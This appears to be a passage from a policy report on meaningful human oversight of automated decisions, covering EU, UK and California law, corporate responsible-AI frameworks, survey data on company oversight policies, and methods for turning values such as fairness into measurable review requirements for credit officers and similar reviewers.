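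| UK GDPR, Article 22A | "no meaningful human involvement" | Influence the outcome in a real way | The organization may usually decide automatically, but must inform the person and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the decision |
| California regulations | "know how to interpret and use" the output | Interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and make or change the decision | The business must give notice, explain its use of the technology on request, and offer an opt-out or, in some cases, a human appeal |

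Having a person sign the final decision may not be enough to take a process outside Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In the SCHUFA case (2023), a German credit agency calculated the probability that people would repay, and banks used the score to decide on loans. The agency argued that the banks made the decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. A credit officer who refuses nearly everyone with a low score therefore does not necessarily take the process outside Article 22. The court did not set a threshold for "strongly", and a high rate of agreement with the score would be ambiguous evidence of it.

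Courts have also looked at what reviewers actually do. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that its staff played more than a symbolic part in deactivating drivers for suspected fraud. In a 2022 case about airline passenger screening under a different EU law, the Court of Justice required authorities to give reviewers objective criteria for checking whether each match had picked out the right person and whether the automated processing was discriminatory. The ruling is one of the clearest legal statements that a reviewer must protect a value as well as correct mistakes.

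The GDPR also gives people subject to a lawful automated decision the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. In a 2025 case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice ruled that a person is also entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied. Handing over a formula does not satisfy this right. A reviewer will need much the same explanation to judge whether an objection has merit.

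Article 22 still applies in its existing form, but in 2025 the Commission proposed amending it as part of a wider reform of data law. Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi) fears that companies could justify automation merely because they had designed their service around it, as Vorniceanu reports in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* (2026). EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) later found that national governments appeared to have dropped the change from their first compromise text. The governments agreed on a negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), but talks cannot begin until the European Parliament has its own.

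The UK, by contrast, now allows most significant automated decisions with safeguards, but keeps stricter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, and ministers can make further rules on what counts as meaningful involvement. The hiring manager in the ICO's example, who only glances at the candidates marked red, would not be meaningfully involved in the decisions about those candidates.

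California's test is the easiest to turn into a checklist. It requires an officer to understand the score, consider other information, and have the authority to change the decision. Businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. A business can sometimes avoid offering an opt-out by letting people appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision, so the regulations encourage appeals as well as review beforehand.

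In September 2026, California added a law on firing decisions that employers leave entirely to AI. The state's privacy regulations also treat firing as a significant decision. Under their test, a manager who signs a software-proposed dismissal without looking at the worker's record does not count as involved.

### What voluntary texts add

Companies also build frameworks around texts that carry no legal penalty. *ISO/IEC 42001* (2023), an international standard, sets out how an organization should manage its AI through policies, assigned roles, risk assessments, audits and corrections. It requires an assessment of how AI systems may affect individuals and society, and its guidance suggests using reviewers who have the authority to override outputs. Outside auditors can certify a company against it. But the company chooses its own objectives and can justify leaving out some controls, so two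 certified lenders may tolerate very different gaps in refusal rates. (IEEE 7000, another standard, deals with turning values into design requirements.)

The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It offers no certificate. It recommends that organizations define who is responsible for oversight, assess and document how that oversight works, and have ways to switch a system off. They should also plan for appeals and overrides after release. Assessing oversight is a useful addition because many policies assume that this safeguard works by default.

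UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) mainly addresses governments. It includes "inclusive public oversight" in human oversight, along with review by individuals, and advises against ceding life-and-death decisions to AI. It gives companies little help with designing a reviewer's job, but gives people outside a company a basis for claiming a role in oversight.

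The most important documents for the AI Act are still missing or unfinished. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting a harmonised standard that covers human oversight, logging and transparency. Companies that follow a harmonised standard are legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council still cited late standards as a reason for postponing the high-risk duties, and they asked the Commission for guidelines covering Articles 14 and 26. ISO has also been preparing ISO/IEC 42105, guidance on human oversight for all types of organizations, which was at an early stage when Corrêa and colleagues wrote in 2025.

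### Do oversight laws make bad systems respectable?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies require. The policies also let a government defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it. When the algorithm fails, the blame moves from the agency and the vendor to a front-line worker, as in Elish's moral crumple zone. A practitioner quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* similarly complains that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea".

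Green would replace human oversight with institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm for a type of decision, an agency would have to justify that use and give evidence that any proposed human review works. The public would then have to review and approve the justification. Under this rule, the Australian officials behind robodebt would have had to show in advance that averaging a year's income could establish a debt, which they could not have done for people with irregular work.

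Legislators can write duties specific enough to test. Article 14 of the AI Act lists five abilities, and AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has published a guideline of more than thirty pages on it. Authorities will be able to fine deployers that breach Article 26 up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. McClune (2026) complains in *AI's human in the loop means you* that nobody says exactly how to carry out or enforce the reviewer's role, which was true of many older policies but is too strong for the AI Act. An inspector could ask a credit officer to reverse a refusal and see whether the applicant's letter changes, check training records, count how often managers cancel overrides, and plant a few wrong refusals among the files.

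Specific duties partly address Green's objection about blame. If the officer lacked training or authority, the lender has broken Article 26 and cannot easily blame her for the failure. The duties do much less to address his point about ability. Providers of most listed systems, including credit models, assess their own compliance, and neither article sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A lender could supply everything on the list and still employ reviewers who miss most unfair refusals.

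The Act takes a step towards Green's alternative by requiring public bodies and lenders to assess the effects on fundamental rights and describe their oversight measures before first using certain high-risk systems. But it doesn't require them to show that the measures work, and the public has no vote on whether the systems are used. Green's demand for evidence before use seems right for private companies too, even if public approval of every bank's software would be impractical.

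### Whose standard of fairness applies

A reviewer who must stop unfair refusals needs a standard of fairness, and the AI Act does not supply one. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, the Act gives no specific guidance on which types or degrees of unequal treatment are unacceptable. Corrêa and colleagues counted five mentions of fairness in its 144 pages and found no definition in the binding part. In practice, the provider often chooses a fairness metric and reports the result to the deployer.

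Suppose the provider of the lender's model promises equal error rates for two ethnic groups of 1,000 applicants each. In both groups, the model accepts 90% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would not. In group A, 900 people would repay, so the model accepts 810 of them and 20 of the other 100, or 830 in total. In group B, 700 would repay, so it accepts 630 of them and 60 of the other 300, or 690 in total. The error rates are equal, as the provider promised, but the lender refuses 17% of group A and 31% of group B.

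Under EU discrimination law, a neutral rule that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination, unless the lender can show that it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. A court might therefore ask whether the lender could predict repayment well enough with less harm to group B. Equal error rates do not answer that question, and EU law sets no fixed percentage that would. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argued in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021) that the law depends too much on context for a single metric to replace it. American employment guidelines have a rule of thumb that a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate suggests a problem. Here the ratio is 0.69 / 0.83, or about 0.83, so these figures would pass if they described hiring.

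Discrimination law takes priority over the provider's metric. Article 26 requires the lender to follow the provider's instructions, but it does not change the lender's other duties under EU and national law. A good score on the metric is therefore at most evidence that the lender has complied with discrimination law. California's employment regulations similarly treat anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, as relevant to a discrimination claim.

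The credit officer could break the law if she tries to correct the gap herself. If she approves applicants from group B whom she would refuse in group A, she treats individuals differently because of their ethnicity, which may be direct discrimination and is much harder to justify. A framework that tells her only to "ensure fairness" could push her towards doing this. She can correct a file that the model has misjudged and report a pattern she notices, but changing the model or the lending criteria is a job for people who can see all the decisions and have legal advice.

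Reviewers need data on ethnicity to find disparities between ethnic groups, but data protection law restricts its use. The 2026 amendments let deployers process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the provision does not require deployers to check for bias.

A credit officer will be able to use Article 26 of the EU AI Act to demand training and authority, and a refused applicant can already use Article 22 of the GDPR to demand that a person reconsider an automated decision. These articles establish what each person is owed, but they are not evidence that either receives it. Enforcement of Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act cannot provide that evidence before December 2027.

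## What company frameworks say, and how many companies have one

Companies largely decide for themselves which values a reviewer must protect, both until the EU's oversight duties apply and for the many AI systems those duties will never cover. Several large companies publish their choices. Nine values are worth looking for in these documents: fairness, dignity, the autonomy of the person affected, explanation, contestability, accountability, privacy, safety, and the welfare of reviewers.

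### How an accurate output can violate a value

*Fairness* concerns how a system distributes benefits and burdens among people. Suppose an employer's software predicts that part-time staff are less likely to finish a training course. They drop out because the employer holds every class on their days off. Turning them away would be unfair even if the prediction is accurate, because the employer caused the difference.

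*Dignity* means treating someone as a person who matters, not only as a case to process. For example, a hospital's software might read a scan correctly and then text the patient at work that her cancer is incurable. A doctor who checked only whether the diagnosis was correct would approve that message.

*Autonomy* is the affected person's ability to make their own choices. For example, a job centre's software calculates which retraining course would raise an unemployed man's income the most, and enrols him without asking. Even if the calculation is correct, he might prefer a lower-paid job near his children's school.

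*Explanation* means giving people reasons they can use. Suppose a lender correctly refuses a woman who could not have repaid the loan, but tells her only that her score was low. She never learns that paying off one credit card would have changed the result. People often need an explanation before they can object, but an explanation does not give them *contestability*. For example, a social network may correctly tell a charity that a filter removed its picture for showing nudity. If the picture comes from a leaflet about checking for breast cancer, the charity still needs somebody who can grant an exception.

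*Accountability* is missing when a factory's scheduling software correctly predicts a quiet week and cancels thirty shifts, and every manager tells the workers who lost pay that the system decided.

Accuracy can make an intrusion on *privacy* worse, as when an employer's software correctly infers from someone's typing that he has early Parkinson's disease.

*Safety* can fail even when a system is accurate, if the system was given the wrong task. For example, a route planner set to find the fastest route may send a lorry past a school at closing time.

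*Welfare of reviewers* is the least obvious of the nine. A filter that detects violent videos with perfect accuracy sends moderators only violent videos, while a less accurate one would also send them some harmless videos by mistake.

These values can also conflict. If a lender refuses a woman a loan because of her husband's unpaid debts, a full explanation would reveal his finances to her. A framework that lists both explanation and privacy without saying which takes priority leaves the reviewer to decide.

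### What companies promise

A company can name a value, such as "we respect privacy", or give reviewers an instruction, such as "do not open medical records to check a credit score". It can also assign someone a duty, such as requiring the head of credit to check every month who opened which records. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) draws a similar distinction between promises that are too general to enforce, such as protecting employees from AI bias, and those that outsiders can check, such as auditing screening tools for bias every year. TELUS, a Canadian telecoms company, made an unusually testable promise not to use AI to generate images of Indigenous peoples.

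Microsoft's *Principles and approach* lists six principles: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. The page is undated but refers to the company's 2026 transparency report. Google's *AI Principles* has three broader headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. In *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*, Richardson and King (2026) say that Google still applies its principles to products and research.

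IBM's *Responsible AI* names five "pillars": explainability, fairness, robustness, transparency and privacy. IBM also has three "impact dimensions", which are human agency, societal wellbeing and environmental sustainability. The German engineering company Bosch published a code for AI in its products in February 2020, which Bosch's *In brief* summarizes.

| Value | Microsoft | Google | IBM | Bosch |
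|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Named | Named, as avoiding "unfair bias" | Named | Only through human rights |
| Dignity | Not named | Only through human rights | Not a heading | A ban on trading off lives, and human rights |
| Autonomy of the person affected | Named loosely, as empowering people | Named loosely, as empowering people | Named, as human agency | Named loosely, as AI being a tool for people |
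| Explanation | Named, as being understandable | Not named | A duty on the "owners and operators" of some systems | Named, as explainable products |
| Contestability | Not named | Only "feedback mechanisms" | Not a heading | A right to appeal in one type of arrangement, with no owner |
| Accountability | Named | Human oversight named, with no owner | An ethics board governs and decides | A "human arbiter", with no role named |
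| Privacy | Named | Named | Named | Only through human rights |
| Safety | Named | Named | Named, as robustness | Named |
| Welfare of reviewers | Not named | Not named | Not a heading | Not named |

Most entries only name a value, and none includes instructions for reviewing a file. Microsoft's separate Responsible AI Standard does include a requirement for human oversight. Dan Leiva, who runs an AI advisory firm, comes closer to giving instructions in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*. He would let AI route packages by fixed rules, have a person look at unusual returns, and leave legal and ethical decisions to people. He also wants companies to name the person responsible and let that person "push the red button" without being penalized. A reviewer could follow this advice, but someone would still have to define which decisions count as ethical.

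IBM goes furthest in saying who is responsible. Its AI Ethics Board, a group of leaders from across the company, governs and makes decisions about how IBM develops and uses AI. The board operates at company level, far above the officer who confirms a refusal. IBM also expects any system whose recommendations could significantly affect individuals to be able to explain how and why it reached a conclusion, and it gives owners and operators a part in making information available.

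Vodafone's framework, as Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO describe it, makes particular people responsible for upholding a value. The company may use customer data in AI systems only when it has a clear legal basis. A board of senior leaders is responsible for AI policy, and a Responsible AI Office ensures compliance. This description relies on information that Vodafone supplied or published, which nobody verified independently.

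Bosch has the clearest rule on dignity, although it doesn't use the word. It will not allow AI to subject people's lives to "some kind of trade-off". This would presumably forbid a car from calculating which of two pedestrians has more years left to live, however accurate the calculation. On fairness and privacy, Bosch relies on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which covers both but does not specify how large a difference in error rates is acceptable.

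Some of the wording protects users more clearly than the people a system affects. On fairness, Microsoft asks how a system can be fair "to the humans who use it". Google wants oversight to align systems with "user goals", alongside social responsibility and human rights. But in a bank, the user of credit software is the credit officer, and the applicant may never see the software. Bosch's provision on appeals is better here because it refers to those affected by the decision.

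Google also promises less in its current text than in its earlier one. It used to say that it would design systems with "appropriate opportunities for feedback, relevant explanations, and appeal". The current text keeps feedback but drops explanations and appeal. Outsiders can no longer cite those commitments, but the change does not show that Google removed any appeal procedure from its products. Google's *Our AI Principles* adds that the company evaluates its systems against benchmarks for safety, privacy and security. Fairness is not on that list, although the principles mention unfair bias.

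These documents mostly address the people who build AI. Bosch wrote its code to guide staff who develop products, and planned to include it in AI training for 20,000 employees. The Korean laboratory LG AI Research has worked with UNESCO on an online ethics course, and Digital Watch's *AI That Empowers Safety Growth and Social Inclusion in Action* reports that the course will teach "ethics by design". Good design can make review easier, but people who review an AI system's output, such as credit officers, also need to know when to override it.

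OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour, so it covers how a model should respond, not how a bank should check a refusal. It matters for human review mainly in training, where people compare a model's answers and need a standard for which is better. A document like this can supply one.

OpenAI has put its Model Spec in the public domain and publishes its updates, so anyone can compare a model's answers with it. But Interconnects' *OpenAI’s Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions* points out that preference data, the record of which answers people preferred, is often tied up in contracts with the firms that supply it. Outsiders therefore usually cannot check whether the raters followed the spec.

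### One label for different arrangements

Companies that promise to keep a human in the loop may mean different things by it. Bosch's *AI code of ethics* gives a parking assistant as an example of human-in-the-loop control, because the car steers itself and the driver can override it at any time. But the car does not wait for the driver's approval, so this is human-on-the-loop control by Baum and Laux's definition.

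Bosch's example of human-on-the-loop is emergency braking, where nobody can intervene. Engineers set the braking conditions in advance, check afterwards whether the system kept to them, and adjust them if needed. This is sensible for a car that must brake in a fraction of a second, but a hiring tool run the same way could reject an applicant before anyone had read the application. Bosch says that people affected by decisions of this type can appeal for review, which would be more useful after a rejected application than after a car has braked too late.

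Bosch uses "human-in-command" for AI that serves only as an aid, for example in classifying objects, while people decide when and how to use the results. Bosch's definition does not mention the decision about whether to use the AI at all, which is central to the High-Level Expert Group's definition. Anyone comparing companies therefore has to check what a person can do, and when, rather than rely on the label.

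### How many companies report a policy

The largest count of company policies comes from the AI Company Data Initiative, which the Thomson Reuters Foundation runs with UNESCO. Its *Responsible AI in practice* covers 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. The researchers included more companies from sectors where they expected AI to pose greater risks to workers and human rights. Within each sector, they favored companies with high market values and many employees, and aimed for about 60% from developed markets. They also added companies that investors nominated. The sample therefore represents large companies rather than businesses in general.

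The researchers collected annual reports, privacy policies, web pages on responsible AI and similar public documents. A language model read them and filled in a questionnaire for each company. It could record an answer only if a document stated it explicitly, and it put anything that needed interpretation in a separate notes field. Analysts spot-checked at least 10% of the sample. The researchers call this "human-in-the-loop quality assurance", although up to 90% of the records could go unchecked by a person.

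Companies were also invited to correct and add to their records. The report thanks 14 companies, fewer than one in 200, for actively sharing their practices, so the figures mostly reflect what companies had published.

| What companies report | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| An AI strategy | 43.7% | 1,300 |
| Board or committee oversight of AI | 40% | 1,190 |
| A team or other resource for AI governance | 31% | 920 |
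| At least one type of AI impact assessment | 28% | 836 |
| An ability to trace ethical impacts to someone responsible | 15.4% | 460 |
| A policy that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% | 370 |
| A human rights impact assessment | 7% | 210 |
| An ethical impact assessment | 5% | 150 |
| A complaints procedure for employees about AI | 2.3% | 70 |

Companies are much more likely to report oversight by a board than a policy on human oversight of AI systems. A board can supervise an AI strategy without anyone deciding who may reverse a refusal. Ethical principles are also far more common in this evidence than named responsibilities. Fowler's *New data reveals AI governance gap between policy and practice*, an article on the initiative's data, reports that nearly half of companies have AI strategies and that 71%, apparently of those with a strategy, include ethical principles.

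Companies that report an impact assessment are nearly five times as likely as other companies to report a human oversight policy. Of the 836 companies that report an assessment, 28.7%, or about 240, also report an oversight policy, compared with about 130, or 6%, of the other 2,136. Companies may learn from an assessment where they need reviewers, but those with large compliance departments may also publish more documents of every kind.

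Data protection assessments, at 18%, are more than twice as common as human rights assessments. Only 9% of companies report any control on bias, and of those, 2%, or about five companies, mention a third-party audit. The closest figure on reviewers' welfare is the 14% of companies with policies to reduce harm from AI to workers. Those policies cover all employees, so we can learn little from the figure about the people who check AI outputs.

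Among companies that name an external framework, 53% cite the EU AI Act, although nearly half of these are based outside the EU. Far fewer cite NIST's framework (12%) or ISO standards (10%). Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO see this as a sign that companies are more likely to adopt a framework when the law requires it. That seems plausible, but citing a law is a weak commitment from a company that has to obey it anyway.

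The report gives two different figures for the share of companies that follow a named framework, 13% and 28.7%. The lower figure must be about right, because most sectors are below 15%.

The five published shares for types of assessment make sense as shares of all 2,972 companies. Fowler (2026), in *The human cost of the AI governance gap*, instead describes the 18% with data protection assessments as a share of the companies that carry out some assessment. Every company in that group reports at least one type, so the shares for all the types should add up to at least 100%, but the five published shares add up to only about 55%. Using all 2,972 companies would mean that about 210 report a human rights assessment, compared with about 60 on Fowler's reading.

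### When silence counts as a no

The same article overstates the finding that 72% of companies do not report an impact assessment, saying that they "conduct no AI impact assessments". Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO warn that a lack of public disclosure does not confirm inaction. The 87.6% without a reported oversight policy includes companies that say they have none and companies that say nothing about one.

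A bank has little reason to publish the manual that tells its credit officers when to override a model's score. The manual might help people cheat the model, and a lawyer could quote it in court. The bank's annual report is more likely to mention the board committee, because investors read the report. Public documents are therefore a poor source of detailed instructions to reviewers, and a count based on them will probably miss many of the most useful instructions.

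Mistakes by the language model are a smaller concern. The method section does not say how often the analysts found errors, but an example gives an idea of their effect. Suppose the model finds 80% of the oversight policies that companies have published, and wrongly records one for 1% of the companies without any. If p is the true share of companies with a published policy, then

0.80p + 0.01(1 − p) = 0.124, so p = 0.114 / 0.79 = 0.144

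The true share of companies with published policies would be about 14%. Even fairly careless reading of public documents would not make a majority look like a minority.

### Why managers give other figures

Asking organizations directly can produce very different figures. In the UK government research mentioned earlier, 84% of organizations that use AI said they check its outputs. That is almost seven times the 12.4% with a public oversight policy, but both figures could be right because they cover different organizations, and an organization can check outputs without having a written policy about it.

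Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO cite a McKinsey finding that 88% of companies used AI in at least one business function in 2025. At that rate, 88 of 100 large companies would use AI. If 84% of those check the outputs, that makes 74. If half of the 74 have a written policy, that leaves 37, and if a third of those publish it, 12 have a public policy. The half and the third are invented, but they show how the number of companies that check AI outputs can be much larger than the number with a public policy without anybody lying.

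Managers may also overstate how much review takes place. They may not want to admit that nobody checks, and a senior manager may know the official procedure but not whether staff follow it when they are busy. A researcher who relies on documents risks underestimating review instead, because the documents may not distinguish a company that reviews its AI systems without reporting it from one that does no review.

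The wording of a survey question can affect the result as much as who answers it. In Deloitte's 2026 *State of AI in the Enterprise* survey, according to TechTarget, only 21% of respondents said they had a mature model for governing AI agents, while 74% of companies planned to deploy agents within two years. The 21% is also self-reported, but it is far below the 84%. "Mature" sets a higher standard than "checking", and agents are newer and harder to supervise than software that produces a score. Because respondents each decided what counted as mature, the 21% is better evidence that managers feel unprepared than of how many companies have adequate controls.

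Surveys of boards suggest that public documents can overstate practice as well as understate it. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO found that 40% of companies report board or committee oversight of AI, but they also cite a Deloitte survey in which only 14% of boards regularly discuss AI. The samples differ, and a committee might handle AI without involving the full board. Still, a company can truthfully report that a committee oversees AI even if the committee rarely meets about it.

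Fern Halper, an industry analyst, complains in TechTarget's article that human oversight can likewise exist in name only. She also worries about the skills of future reviewers. In call centres, AI agents take over the simpler work from junior staff, who then have less chance to learn how to handle the difficult cases that the agents pass on to them.

Babak Hodjat, chief AI officer at the technology company Cognizant, says that people must sign off on the transactions that some of its internal agents start, based on legal, regulatory or ethical criteria. As the company comes to trust the agents more, it lets them decide more by themselves and calls in a person for unusual cases, which another agent sometimes chooses. Cognizant could truthfully report human oversight before and after this change, but afterwards a person would see only the transactions that the software had picked out.

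## How a value becomes a requirement, a measure and a threshold

To turn a value such as fairness into a working rule for its credit officers, a lender has to find out whom its system affects and name the values at stake for those people. It must then write a requirement, choose a measure, set a threshold, name an owner, and decide in advance what happens when the measure misses the threshold. IEEE 7000, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, gives a general procedure for the early steps. Microsoft's internal rules are a good example of the later ones.

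### From people to requirements

IEEE approved the standard in June 2021, and two international standards bodies later adopted its text unchanged under the title *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2022). According to an article in Technology and Society, the standard has four main processes: exploring how and where people will use the system, finding and ranking values, writing requirements, and designing the system around the risks to those values. A fifth process covers transparency.

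In *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022), a team finds the values by answering three questions with representatives of the people affected. Each question comes from a school of moral philosophy. The table shows possible answers at a lender.

| Question | A possible answer |
|---|---|
| Utilitarianism: what good and harm would follow if people used the system at scale? | Fewer bad debts, but every bank refuses the same families |
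| Virtue ethics: how would it affect people's character in the long run? | Officers stop forming their own view of an applicant |
| Duty ethics: which principles does the team want to preserve in society? | Nobody should lose a home without a hearing |

Teams can add a fourth question from the local philosophical or spiritual tradition. The questions produce many answers. In three case studies, each stakeholder named 16 to 19 values on average. Students who studied a Viennese telemedicine start-up listed 54 ways it could harm a value and 63 values it could promote.

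Spiekermann and Winkler advise against starting from a ready-made list of principles. In one exercise, students assessed an app that would track older customers inside a fashion shop. Students who had read a list that included privacy named privacy as the main ethical issue. Students who skipped the list and talked to customers in the shop found that people cared most about getting help quickly, and minded sharing their location less if they got it. The list may not explain the whole difference, because the second group had also met customers, but the exercise is a good reason to consult refused applicants before writing rules about them.

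The team then sorts what it has heard into three layers. A *core value* is something people want for its own sake, such as helpfulness. A *value quality* is a way the core value shows up in practice, such as quick access to staff. A *value disposition* is the system feature that makes that quality possible, such as a large green help button. Because stakeholders rarely think of everything, the team adds qualities from law and philosophy. For example, a refused applicant may ask for a polite letter without knowing that data protection law also gives her a right to contest an automated decision.

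Executives and stakeholder representatives rank the core values instead of trading them off against each other. Their criteria include whether the system is good for society, whether the organization uses people merely as a means, and whether its leaders can personally accept responsibility for the ranking. They must also consider existing law and guidelines, which would move privacy back up the shop's list whatever its customers prefer.

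Finally, the team writes each value quality as an *ethical value requirement* and enters it in a value register. In Spiekermann and Winkler's example, users can consent to data processing in an easy and informed way, where "informed" means that laypeople can find the information instantly and understand it. A requirement can include a number to test against later. It can also concern staffing instead of software, as many requirements for human review do. For example, the shop's help button is useless unless the shop hires enough people to respond.

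A specialist called a Value Lead guides the process but is not "the person in charge of ethics", since managers and engineers share the work. The procedure asks a lot of an organization, including time, money and support from the top. Spiekermann was vice-chair of the group that wrote the standard, so this is an insider's account. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) points out that the IEEE 7000 series is centred on developers and voluntary, which may limit what it can do about large-scale risks. A lender that buys its model could still use the procedure to design its own review. Its register might contain this entry:

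| Step | The lender's entry |
|---|---|
| People affected | Applicants, their families, and the officers who review refusals |
| Value | Fairness |
| Requirement | A wrongly refused applicant has a similar chance of rescue in every group |
| Measure | The catch rate for each group, over four weeks |
| Threshold | At least 50% in each group, with a gap of no more than 10 percentage points |
| Owner | The head of credit quality, whose bonus does not depend on speed |
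| On failure | A second officer reads every refusal, in all groups, before the letter goes out |

The lender should choose the threshold before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to pick a number it already meets.

### Testing the people who oversee

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Standard, v2* dates from 2022, although the policy archive AGORA lists its copy as Microsoft (2024). Its Goal A5 requires every Microsoft AI system to support "informed human oversight and control". Suppose a Microsoft team is building a credit tool.

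The team first lists everyone who will troubleshoot, manage, operate, oversee or control the tool, and records their duties in the impact assessment. For the credit tool, the list includes the officer who confirms refusals and the manager who can stop the letters. The team then works out what these people need from the screens, alerts, reports and training materials. They have to understand the tool's intended uses, how to work with it, how to interpret what it does, when and how to override or interrupt it, and how to stay aware of automation bias. Where it can, the team designs the screens, alerts, reports and training materials to meet these needs.

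The team must then define how it will evaluate whether each person can carry out each duty "in realistic conditions of system use", choose metrics or rubrics (written descriptions of good and poor performance), and set release criteria. It runs the evaluation on a near-release version and documents the results. Microsoft recommends that user researchers design the test. To make the credit tool's test realistic, they might give twelve officers a normal day's queue with some wrong refusals in it. They might require all twelve to find the override and the group to catch at least half of the errors.

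Goal A5 has four limitations, however. First, it sets no numbers, so a team could choose an easy criterion. Second, if Microsoft does not control the screen or the oversight, as when a bank builds the tool into its own software, the team gives the bank guidance instead of running the test. Third, the goal does not require the team to delay the release if the tool misses a criterion. The team consults the reviewers named in the impact assessment and writes a plan for managing the gap until someone can close it. By comparison, if evidence shows that a system is unfit for an intended use, the team must withdraw that use from customer materials and warn customers, close the gap, or discontinue the system. Fourth, teams must decide how often to repeat their tests of fitness for purpose and quality of service after release, but Goal A5 has no such requirement for tests of oversight.

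The same document's fairness goal on quality of service would fill one of these gaps. Under this goal, teams record any minimum performance level for all groups and a maximum difference between groups. These figures apply to the AI system, but a lender could apply the same pair to its reviewers, as in the register above. It would need both because reviewers could reduce the difference by doing worse for the better-served group.

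### The 2026 rewrite

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes a rebuilt Standard, which more than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped develop. A Developer Chapter covers the models, platforms and applications Microsoft makes. Core requirements apply to each of these layers, and scenario requirements cover particular cases such as AI agents, so the company can add rules for a new technology without rewriting the whole document.

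The new Deployer Chapter applies when Microsoft gives its employees another company's AI application or offers one to the public through its own websites and products. Teams must check whether the application is a restricted use, which cannot proceed, or a sensitive use, which needs further review. They assess the risks of how people will really use it, and record the risk that remains and their reasons for going ahead. They provide guidance for the people who monitor the application, a way to override or halt it, and training. They may also consider how it could change people's roles.

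This addresses an important weakness of the 2022 text, because the deployer controls training and workload. But Microsoft does not mention testing overseers against release criteria, the strongest part of Goal A5, in its description of the chapter. If the chapter has no such test, a team could supply the guidance, the override and the training without finding out whether anyone can use them.

For agents, the company relies heavily on approval gates, which make the software wait for a person before a sensitive or irreversible action. Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars, needs the user's explicit approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user gave permission in the initial instructions. This exception reduces the number of approval prompts, but it also means that someone who writes "send it when it's ready" has approved an email they have not read.

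### Deciding which cases a person sees

An organization can sort cases by severity, reversibility and uncertainty to choose which ones its reviewers spend time on. A refused mortgage is more severe than a refused store card. It is also harder to reverse, because the house may have gone to another buyer before the bank corrects its mistake. Uncertainty is high when the model's score is close to the cut-off, or when the applicant is unlike the people in the model's training data.

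*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) proposes a matrix that plots how much the AI influences a decision against the consequence of a wrong decision. The consequence combines how severe the harm would be, how probable it is, and whether anyone could detect the error in time.

| Influence of the AI | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Medium risk | Medium-high risk | High risk |
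| Medium | Low-medium risk | Medium risk | Medium-high risk |
| Low | Low risk | Low-medium risk | Medium risk |

High risk calls for human-in-command oversight, medium to medium-high risk calls for human-in-the-loop oversight, and low to medium risk calls for human-on-the-loop oversight. Automated patient scheduling has medium influence and low consequence, so staff only monitor it. Software that predicts which students will struggle has high influence and medium consequence, so a teacher or counsellor checks each prediction before acting on it.

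The matrix leaves room for disagreement because medium risk falls under two arrangements. Kandikatla and Radeljić write that credit approval typically needs human-in-the-loop review, but their worked example of a bank loan is classified as human-in-command. In that example, a loan officer reviews the AI's recommendation and makes the final decision, which is human-in-the-loop by the usual definition, with an added power to pause the model. The matrix also does not treat reversibility as a separate factor, so a lender would have to add it. The three worked examples illustrate the proposal but do not test whether sorting cases this way prevents harm.

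The rival approach uses technical metrics to set the level of review. In uncertainty-based escalation, the software sends a person only the cases in which its confidence is low. Other systems use metrics to block model updates automatically. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of how engineers build ethical requirements into the running of machine learning systems. In some of them, engineers write legal and ethical requirements as machine-readable rules, with thresholds that a new model must meet before it is released. For example, a lender could block any version of its model whose error rates for two groups differ by more than five percentage points.

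Software can apply such rules to every case and every update with little effort. But a model can be confidently wrong. If it learned from old data to associate foreign diplomas with default, it will refuse applicants who hold them with high confidence, and escalation will never bring their files to an officer. Nirujan and colleagues also found that human oversight received less coverage than topics such as auditing and compliance. Few studies explained how to assign responsibility to people or fit their decisions into the workflow, and few demonstrated long-term use in production. The two researchers who screened the literature often disagreed at first about which studies qualified, so the boundaries of the sample are somewhat arbitrary.

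A lender can combine the approaches. It should use severity and reversibility to decide whether a person must review a case, and can then use the model's uncertainty to help decide which files officers read first or longest. If it used uncertainty alone, officers would miss the mistakes the model made with high confidence.

### One week at the lender

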